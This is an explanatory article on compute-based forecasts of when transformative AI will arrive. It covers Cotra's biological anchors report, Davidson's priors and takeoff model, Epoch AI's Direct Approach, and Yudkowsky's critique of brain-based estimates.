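# Biological anchors and compute-based forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

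## How did Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report arrive at a date around 2050?

Compute-based forecasts try to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive from the amount of computation needed to build it. TAI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step by a computer. A forecaster estimates how many FLOP it would take to build TAI, projects how many a company could afford in each future year, and finds the first year in which a company could afford enough. The number of FLOP required is the hardest part to estimate because nobody has built TAI yet. One way to estimate it is to use a biological anchor, which is a quantity from biology, such as the amount of computation a brain performs, as a guide.

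Ajeya Cotra made the most influential forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report she circulated in July 2020. She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI and had been acting since 2016 on the view that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Cotra told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a good case for that estimate, because the answer affected how much to spend on AI and whom to fund.

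Earlier forecasts by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others put human-level AI at about the time when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. Cotra thought this left out most of the computation needed, because finding a program that behaves like a mind takes more computation than running it. Her report is mainly an attempt to estimate how much computation that search would take.

### The quantities in the model

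A neural network's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets them by running the network on a very large number of examples and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch. Training happens once, and its computation is measured as a total in FLOP. Running the finished model takes far less computation, measured in FLOP per second. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train.

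Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and researchers call this fall algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines it with hardware: it is the physical training computation multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year, here 2020. With that, the logic of the report fits in one line:

**TAI becomes affordable in the first year in which (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent on the largest training run) × (algorithmic gain since 2020) exceeds the training FLOP that TAI would have required in 2020.**

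To estimate what it would take to build TAI, Cotra first defined it by its economic effect. World output was doubling about every 25 years, and TAI would make it double every two and a half. She then narrowed the target to a "transformative model", a single trained network that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. Such a model could have gaps and be somewhat less capable than a person overall, so it need not be AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do.

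Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, gives several reasons for basing the forecast on computation. Many successful deep learning techniques were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation, suggested that more computation would bring regular returns. Computation is also easy to count. Cotra told Filan that people disagree wildly about how impressive AI has become, which makes it hard to forecast by plotting that progress and extending the line. Some told her that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and had a thousand years to go, others that it had solved vision, hearing and language and that these only needed assembling.

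### Six anchors

Every anchor except the genome's parameter count depends on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra took this estimate from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose central figure was about 10^15 FLOP per second. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also perform complex computation internally, but synapses outnumber them about a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to perform far more computation than a synapse to change the total much.

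From this Cotra built six hypotheses about the training requirement, all of them conditional on the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median training FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network with feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
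| Genome | Training a model with brain-like computation but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
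| None of these | A requirement above every anchor | no estimate | 10% |

(These are Cotra's figures. Epoch AI's guide has the short and long weights the other way round, and medians of 10^32 and 10^37 for those two rows.)

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. That was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra raised the estimate by a factor of a thousand because existing systems needed much more experience than a person gets (AlphaStar had played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes), and babies may start with knowledge that evolution built in. Human-made artefacts also tend to cost far more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

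Even after this adjustment, the hypothesis left a fair chance that a few million dollars' worth of computation would have been enough to train a transformative model in 2020. Cotra found that hard to believe, because several companies could easily have paid for it and none had produced anything transformative. So she ruled out requirements below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

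At the other end, the evolution anchor estimates the computation in the whole search that produced human brains. Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation going on in all animals at a typical moment. Most of those animals were tiny, so she used nematode worms as the average ancestor. She assumed 10^21 of them at a time, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^25 FLOP per second and 10^41 FLOP in all. All the human brains alive today perform slightly less computation per second than those worms. She regarded this anchor as close to a ceiling because populations in nature are much larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy measure of intelligence.

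The genome anchor lies between these extremes. Evolution searched over genomes rather than brains, and a human genome holds only 750 megabytes, so researchers might also be able to search over something compact. Cotra doubted it, because such a model would perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform between one and a hundred. She also argued that if the genome's size determined the cost of learning to learn, it should have cost only a couple of million dollars to train a system that picks up a new video game as fast as a person, but nobody had trained one.

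### The neural-network formula

Most of the weight, 65%, rests on the three neural-network anchors. Here Cotra asked what it would cost to train an ordinary network of about the brain's computing power:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8**

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the system must process for each useful training signal. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of training samples, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the samples.

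Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs are usually worse than nature's, though a transformative model might not need the full human range of abilities. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and resolves less. Dividing F by about 30, a typical ratio of computation to parameters, gives P of about 3 × 10^14, roughly the number of synapses in a brain. With her value of 1,700 for K, the network would need about 6 × 10^14 samples, or two per parameter.

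For a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, the product is 10^16 × 32 × (6 × 10^14), or about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This is about twenty times the median of 10^31 that Cotra reports for this anchor. She combined whole probability distributions for the inputs, not their central values, which may account for the difference. For a given network, the compute requirement is proportional to the horizon, H. A horizon a thousand times longer, about nine hours, raises the requirement to 2 × 10^35 FLOP, and a horizon of a year, about a thousand times longer again, raises it to 2 × 10^38.

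Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She explained it to Filan by comparing what counts as one data point in different cases. A language model predicts the next word and immediately gets feedback on whether it was right. A StarCraft player may have to finish a ten-minute game to get feedback, and an animal lives for years before it either reproduces or fails to.

Her argument for long horizons starts from how fast people learn. A professional gamer trains for a few years, whereas AlphaStar needed hundreds of thousands of years. A model that could replace workers across the economy, or do original science, would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as quickly as a person can. Cotra thought researchers would probably have to train a model to learn that well (meta-learning) rather than write the learning algorithm by hand. It may take months to tell which of two similar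 models learns better, just as each generation in evolution took months or years.

She also applied the formula to a smaller case, learning new video games at human speed. She assumed this would take a network of 3 billion parameters, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with a horizon of an hour. The formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. If that is right, the poor results of meta-learning so far were unsurprising, because nobody had spent close to that much on it.

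Several things could shorten the horizon. People can reward good moves before the final result is known, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. Long reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn separately. A long task may also depend mostly on skills that take little time to carry out. OpenAI's Dota-playing system beat strong human players at a 20-minute game with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because it had better reflexes in combat.

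Cotra sketched a case in which a fraction *q* of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if *q* is 0.2. In 2020, forecasters could not determine by experiment which was closer to the truth.

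### Where the weights came from

Cotra treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default because it assumes ordinary architectures, ordinary scaling and no shortcut around slow feedback. She estimated about an 80% chance that the computation it requires, or less, would be enough, and thought a reasonable person could put the chance at one in three but not much lower. She gave the medium-horizon network the largest share of probability because she expected shortcuts to reduce the problem of slow feedback considerably but not eliminate it.

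These weights are judgements, and Cotra told Filan that assigning them was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Most of her critics objected to the weights rather than the calculations within each anchor. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticised its ecumenical approach in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. When Cotra tested the mixture by giving all six anchors equal weight, the median barely moved, but the chances of TAI within five or ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most, changed quite a lot.

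The table shows why the median is stable. The three anchors that require the least compute have 35% of the weight, so the median falls in the medium-horizon range, around 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP. In 2020, a training run of that size would have cost more money than exists. The date therefore depends on how fast the gap between required and affordable compute closes.

### Three trends that close the gap

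**Hardware prices.** Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation would then halve every two and a half years, levelling off after falling by a factor of about a million. Prices had recently been falling more slowly, but she gave some weight to the faster long-run trend and to savings from chips designed for deep learning. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare Cotra's inputs with those of other forecasters, reports that Cotra had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's technical forecasts, and that she considered her hardware price estimates "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates.

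Cotra also forecast how much developers would be willing to spend on training. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, up from a few million in 2020. After that, spending would double every two years and reach about $100 billion by 2040. She based this forecast on how much cash big technology companies held and how much they could borrow. With the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind, she capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy and let the cap grow by 3% a year.

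**Algorithmic progress.** This component had the thinnest evidence. In a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra admits that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, and recorded how much computation this took. The amount fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. The series included six models, all doing the same task.

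Cotra then assumed a slower rate for TAI, with the compute requirement halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Image classification was a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers could optimise directly, whereas nobody can optimise the compute needed for a transformative model that does not exist. She also capped the total improvement, at factors ranging from 100 for the anchors that need the least compute to 100,000 for evolution, because she thought a lower initial requirement left less room for reduction. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

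At these rates, the price of compute would halve six times between 2025 and 2040, so a dollar would buy about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP and $100 billion would buy 2.6 × 10^30. The short-horizon requirement would have fallen a hundredfold, from 10^31 to 10^29 FLOP, well within that budget. The medium-horizon requirement would have fallen a thousandfold to 3 × 10^31, still about twelve times too much, but at the same rates it would become affordable in another four or five years. The long-horizon requirement would still be more than four orders of magnitude too large in 2040.

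### The result, and what it dates

Cotra's full model combines the limits on each trend with the whole spread of requirements. It yields a probability of about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the method had. Two years later, she moved it to 2040.

The curve flattens late in the century because of the model's assumptions. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* points out that hardware and algorithms both reach their assumed limits after 45 to 50 years, after which only economic growth adds to the computation a company can buy. Cotra also reserved 10% for "none of these" and assumed that in that case TAI would not come this century, which keeps the total probability below 90%.

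Other inputs that she considered defensible give very different curves. She published a conservative and an aggressive version alongside her best guess. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives their probabilities for 2036 as 2% for the conservative version, 18% for the best guess and 45% for the aggressive version.

These are all dates when somebody could afford the training run. Cotra used affordability as a proxy for TAI's arrival, but she told Filan that TAI could come sooner if a collection of specialised systems, perhaps with some conventional programming, transformed the economy before any single model could. It could come later if companies had the computation but lacked the data, or the simulated environments in which a model would practise long tasks. A very large run also takes time to finish after someone has paid for it, a delay she mostly left out.

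Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* adds that AI well short of transformative might still earn a great deal of money, or help researchers make computation cheaper, and so bring the decisive training run forward. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, leaned towards thinking the forecast date was too late. Cotra thought her model probably gave too high a chance of TAI in the first few years after the report, because there would be little time to overcome an unforeseen obstacle such as regulation. She thought it probably gave too low a chance more than fifty years out, because by then researchers would probably have found some route other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

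## What did Davidson and Epoch do differently?

Cotra's date depends on a comparison with the brain and on trends in price, spending and algorithms, whose speeds she fixed in advance. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, made a forecast in 2021 that didn't use the brain comparison. In 2023 he brought it back, but let the trends speed up as AI took over research. Epoch AI kept the trends steady and estimated the training requirement from the measured performance of language models.

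### Sixty-four years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked how likely this person, in 2021, should think AGI is in the years ahead. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

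He treated each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such cases, puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After 64 failures that is 1/66 a year, or about 20% by 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 the new field had a 50% chance of building AGI in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the built-in 50% with a first-trial probability, p, which the forecaster chooses:

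**Chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)**

With p at 1/300 and n at 64, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Each further year without AGI adds one to the denominator. The probability of no AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is therefore 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance that it arrives by then. Davidson also tried a version that counts each failure twice, and the result fell only to 3.6%.

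Sixty-four years of failure have lowered the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the forecast depends mostly on p. A value of 1/50 gives 12% by 2036, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%. To choose p, Davidson looked at the histories of comparable projects. He listed 11 great successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he thought a field like AI might have a 25% chance of reaching its goal in a century, which corresponds to a p of 1/300. A notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Because inventions that transform work and society are very rare, he put p for AGI below 1/130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

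A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970, and they use far more computers. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so the years from 2020 to 2036 would contain a disproportionate number of trials. If those 16 years contained as many trials as the previous 64, for example, the formula above would give 64/427, or 15%, instead of 4%. Davidson's central estimates were 8% when he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted computation.

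Davidson gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. His 8% is close to the 10% Open Philanthropy had been acting on, but over longer periods his probabilities are much lower than Cotra's. Epoch AI's review of both models lists 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100 for Davidson's, against 47% and 78% for Cotra's.

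The difference arises because Cotra's model includes an estimate of how much computation is required and Davidson's does not. Her probability is concentrated in the decades when that much computation becomes affordable. Under Davidson's formula, with yearly trials and p at 1/300, the chance of AGI reaches 50% only 363 years after 2020. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are moving, while admitting that some people consider this the most important evidence. His result is a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the technology, and it makes sense to adjust it after looking.

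A constant annual chance of success is also unrealistic if AGI requires several breakthroughs in sequence, since nobody could have made the last one in 1957. Davidson tested models that require such a sequence. Their annual chance of success starts much lower than the simple model's but is within a factor of two of it after a few decades, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does.

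### Letting AI speed up its own development

In Cotra's model, AI contributes nothing to research until TAI arrives. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) kept her distribution of training requirements but changed this assumption. He defined AGI as AI that could readily perform almost all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit it into their work within a year if they made that a priority. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

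Weaker AI would automate part of the economy first. Davidson set the threshold for a very large effect, worth about $10 trillion a year, at 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate the easiest 20%. His central value for the gap was four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% threshold at 10^32 FLOP, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

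The evidence for that number is loose. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. If that held over a much wider range, a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, surely enough to cross the gap. Training a model ten times larger might take only 100 times as much computation. But if the easy tasks need feedback every few seconds and the hard ones every few months, Cotra's horizon lengths alone imply more than five orders of magnitude.

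The simulation then repeats a cycle:

1. It works out the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks AI can perform.
2. Automated tasks raise economic output and the amount of research done each year. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can move to the other half, which doubles output. The AIs can also do far more of their own half than people did, but the human tasks become a bottleneck, so Davidson puts the total gain at between two and eight times.
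3. More research improves chips and algorithms. In his fit to past data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brought about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling for software brought about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.
4. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up". The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a limit, and research budgets grow faster too.

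Better chips, better algorithms and more money make the next training run larger, so AI automates more tasks and the cycle speeds up.

Davidson calls the time from 20% to 100% automation the takeoff. In his full model, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years with rising human investment alone, and about five when automation is included. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions, the median was about three years. It was shorter partly because the gap cannot be large if AGI itself needs little computation, and partly because in some runs AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

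Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than his figure for Cotra's model. Some of the difference comes from a higher ceiling on spending, and some from allowing developers to make up for a weaker model by running it with enormous amounts of computation. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* isolates the effect of the feedback loop. Full automation comes around 2040 with the default inputs, and in 2053 with partial automation switched off. If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap between it and the requirement for useful AI brings AGI forward, because useful AI appears earlier and has longer to help.

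### Can one number stand for all progress?

Davidson's simulation measures hardware and algorithms on a single scale, effective compute, and depends on the assumption that a better algorithm is worth a fixed multiple of extra hardware. A reviewer of the draft argued in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this is false for at least one important advance. Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, improve faster with computation than the LSTM networks that preceded them, so their advantage grows with the size of the training run. By the reviewer's calculation, an advantage measured at 10^24 FLOP would be about 150 times larger at 10^36. Three such advances before AGI would make the model's estimate of software progress too low by a factor of several million.

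Some advances may not fit on the scale. The reviewer gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before answering. This changes what a trained model can do without improving training efficiency as the software figures measure it. The reviewer thought a similar trick might well produce AGI within the decade, much sooner than the simulation allows.

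The same review found an error in the opposite direction. Davidson had averaged several estimates of the gap, but most were lower bounds, and the right way to combine lower bounds is to take the largest. That would mean a wider gap and a slower takeoff. AI had passed the best humans at Go while barely starting on other kinds of work, so the range of difficulty within one field is weak evidence of the range across an economy.

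Another difficulty is that the model's code calculates the requirement for every level of automation from just two numbers, the AGI requirement and the gap. Suppose a forecaster decides that full automation needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but still thinks 10^32 is enough for the easiest 20% of tasks. The requirement for automating 5% of tasks then falls about twelvefold, and investors "wake up" roughly two and a half years earlier, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. The link makes some sense, since tasks that vary widely in difficulty above the 20% mark may also vary widely below it, but nobody has shown that they do.

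Davidson acknowledged that the framework assumes continuous progress within current methods and ignores limits on data and delays in deployment. To account for sudden advances, he adjusted the output using his judgment. His median for the takeoff stayed at three years, but he widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The wider range reflects the uncertainty better but doesn't fix the scale. The claim that partial automation brings AGI closer needs much weaker assumptions than the three-year estimate.

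### Reading the requirement off a scaling law

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach in 2023. It estimates the point at which a language model's writing becomes so hard to tell from an expert's that the model could do the expert's job. Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* uses scientific papers as the main example because he assumes that anyone who can reliably produce good ones can do the research behind them.

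A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Some of the loss is irreducible because human writing is never fully predictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text. It also equals the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell whether a human or the model wrote the text. The unit for this evidence is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms.

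An ideal judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of nine to one. The natural logarithm of nine is 2.2, so the judge needs 2.2 nats of evidence. People are less efficient, and if they need 50 times as much text, the total rises to 110 nats. For the model to pass as human over 10,000 tokens, each token must provide no more than 110/10,000, or 0.011 nats.

A scaling law turns this into computation. The Direct Approach uses the one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 while developing their language model Chinchilla:

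**Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss, so the other two terms must add up to 0.011. Epoch AI's central values are 306 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and the combination that reaches the target with the least compute has about 10^14 parameters and 2 × 10^17 tokens. This is roughly 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, about the same as Cotra's formula gives for a brain-sized network with a 32-second horizon.

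In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed DeepMind's data from a graph in its paper and found that the published law did not fit the data. In their corrected version, loss falls faster as data grows, with β at about 0.37. Reaching the same target of 0.011 nats then takes about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly two orders of magnitude less. Small changes in the exponents matter this much because the method extends the law far beyond the models DeepMind trained.

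Barnett and Besiroglu regard the result as an upper bound. If nobody can tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model must be as competent as a scientist, since any weakness would reveal it. But an AI could be a much better scientist than any human and still be easy to recognise. Developers may also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating people's writing. The bound is "soft" because it depends on the scaling law and the chosen inputs being right. To turn the bound into a forecast, Epoch AI shrinks the distance between each requirement and 10^25 FLOP by two sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. It then lowers the probability of requirements that training runs had already reached.

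Epoch AI polled its own staff to estimate the length of text and the judge's inefficiency. The 80% range for the length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The median for the inefficiency was 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. Researchers could measure the inefficiency by experiment, which Barnett considered an advantage over Cotra's anchors, but he still thought it most likely that the approach would "end up being useless for forecasting TAI".

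One commenter on Barnett's post objected that important papers go beyond earlier work, so a model that matches the existing literature may only be good at rehashing it. The commenter also doubted that a scaling law fitted to internet text applies to science. Barnett broadly agreed, but he did not think these flaws were devastating and thought he had probably still improved on biological anchors. The objection about new ideas is harder to answer, because a judge reading for style and coherence could fail to notice that a paper contains no discovery.

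### What the superforecasters' numbers implied

The rest of Epoch AI's forecast works like Cotra's, but with faster trends. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years. Epoch AI started from a halving time of about nine months, measured on image recognition, and then adjusted it for other kinds of AI.

When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested the model in 2023, its default settings gave a median arrival date of 2036 for TAI and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050. Epoch AI revised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress that October, and the model now gives a median of 2029.

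Hadshar also ran the model with inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. They expected slower algorithmic progress than Epoch AI did, and much slower growth in spending on the largest training runs (6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91%). With their inputs, the model's median date for TAI moved to 2065, and the probability of TAI by 2070 was 53%. Yet when the organisers asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of TAI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. For the tournament's experts, the modelled probability was 65%, compared with a direct answer of 16%.

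The two questions differed slightly. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, whereas the model only estimates whether somebody could afford the training run. The superforecasters also supplied only a few of the model's inputs, and the training requirement still came from Epoch AI. Someone could consistently accept the slow trends and still give a low probability if they expected a much higher training requirement or a long delay between capable AI and explosive growth. The comparison doesn't show whether the superforecasters expected either of these or had simply never put their views together in this way.

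### Choosing how much to invest

In 2025, Epoch AI built on Davidson's approach with GATE, a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues. GATE kept the link from effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can perform, and from there to economic output. Hardware and software still improve with research spending. The main change is in how investment is determined. Davidson set its growth rates before and after a wake-up, while GATE calculates the split between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital that would maximise the economy's welfare over time. Expanding any of these investments too quickly carries extra costs. Investment therefore responds to the expected returns from automation, and can rise steeply years before AI can do most of the work.

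## Can a calculation based on the brain date AGI at all?

To forecast TAI from computation, Cotra and Epoch AI had to estimate how much computation it would take to train something nobody yet knew how to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks such estimates are useless for predicting when TAI will arrive. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imagined conversations with earlier forecasters and with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report. Yudkowsky wrote both sides, so OpenPhil's answers are only his guesses at what a defender would say. Karnofsky and others soon replied, and the debate resumed in 2025.

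### The missing curve

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available and how much AGI requires, and that the requirement falls as researchers learn more about building minds. AGI becomes possible once the available hardware meets the requirement. Forecasters can extrapolate the growth in hardware, but Yudkowsky claims that nobody can predict how the requirement will fall, and that this ruins the calculation however carefully they treat the rest.

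Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec, who estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but AGI did not follow. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec is confident because even two tenfold errors would move his date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec is arguing about the wrong facts, since hardware as powerful as a brain doesn't help someone who has no idea how to program it.

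Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that Moravec had predicted AGI for 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted a sentence in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano took the forecast to be a broad range between those years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, checked the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. On that reading, the forecast hasn't failed yet. The example still shows that matching the brain's speed wasn't enough to produce AGI, but it is poor evidence that biological estimates miss by decades.

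In about 2006, someone online tried to correct Moravec by estimating how much computation evolution had used to produce the brain. They got around 10^43 operations (Yudkowsky has forgotten the exact figure) and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Cotra's evolution anchor, at 10^41, is a similar estimate. Yudkowsky thinks each new forecaster picks a different biological quantity and repeats the same error. He argues that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that you can't predict how much engineers will need from how much evolution used. He points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would date AGI to the year when computers could draw 20 watts.

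Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed roughly insect-like abilities at an insect's power consumption. Computation has something like this track record, so the analogy with watts doesn't show that computation is irrelevant. But the analogy does mean the forecaster must show that brains and machines get similar results from similar amounts of computation.

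The evidence for that is thin. Part of it is a short comparison of natural designs with human ones, which suggests that the performance gap between them is about the same across fields. One defender of Cotra's report, replying to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), called this support "very small and fragile" and wanted somebody to check whether the same pattern held for the artefacts of 1950 or 2000.

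In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander also thought the report deserved some weight if natural and artificial designs usually have efficiencies within a few orders of magnitude of each other and if computation reliably drives progress. His update was modest, and he described it as not literally zero.

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the second of those assumptions in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought hardware explained more of AI's progress than human labour did, because the computation used had grown by many orders of magnitude and the labour by only a few. He concluded that forecasters should consider labour and time but put the most effort into computation. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that a research workforce of constant size still produces better algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean that algorithms matter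 little. Shulman's argument is a good reason to track computation when judging how fast AI is progressing, but it doesn't establish how much computation AGI would require.

Yudkowsky was willing to grant Cotra's projection of hardware progress, but the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that her result depends on Moore's law continuing, that is, on computation getting steadily cheaper for decades. Her figures support this objection. At the prices she projected for 2040, the medium-horizon network would cost about $1.2 trillion to train. If prices stayed at the level she projected for 2025, it would cost about $75 trillion, and no plausible growth in spending could make up the difference.

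### Which way the estimate errs

Yudkowsky also argues that any estimate of the computing power needed for AGI will be too high if it is based on known methods, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less. He suggests that in 1960 someone with unlimited computing power and no idea how minds work might have had to re-run evolution, using 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, the method researchers now use to adjust a network's parameters, reduced the number of operations needed by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects further discoveries to reduce it towards the number needed to run a single brain, or lower.

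Yudkowsky gives physical reasons for thinking the compute requirement could go lower. Neurons can perform only about 100 steps in sequence per second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do one after another with fewer operations. He also says the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, a commenter who works from the physics of computation, disputed that figure and thinks the brain is already close to the practical limits. Even if Yudkowsky's figure is right, using excess energy doesn't imply that the brain performs unnecessary operations, so his argument from sequential speed is stronger.

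Cotra's model already allows for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky replies that the people who build AGI will use a different method from the one she models, rather than the same method with faster algorithms, and that her formula doesn't describe how this different method uses computation.

Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character then objects that if the estimate gives no information about when AGI will arrive, Yudkowsky can't know that it is too late. To call it predictably too late, he has to accept that something like Cotra's route would work with about as much compute as she estimates. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice to that". He answers that the biological estimate gives very little information about the date, and that his own view of AI separately makes him expect AGI sooner. These claims are consistent, but the first doesn't support the second. He offers no model for the second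 and declines to name a median, saying only that his behaviour implies one well before 2050.

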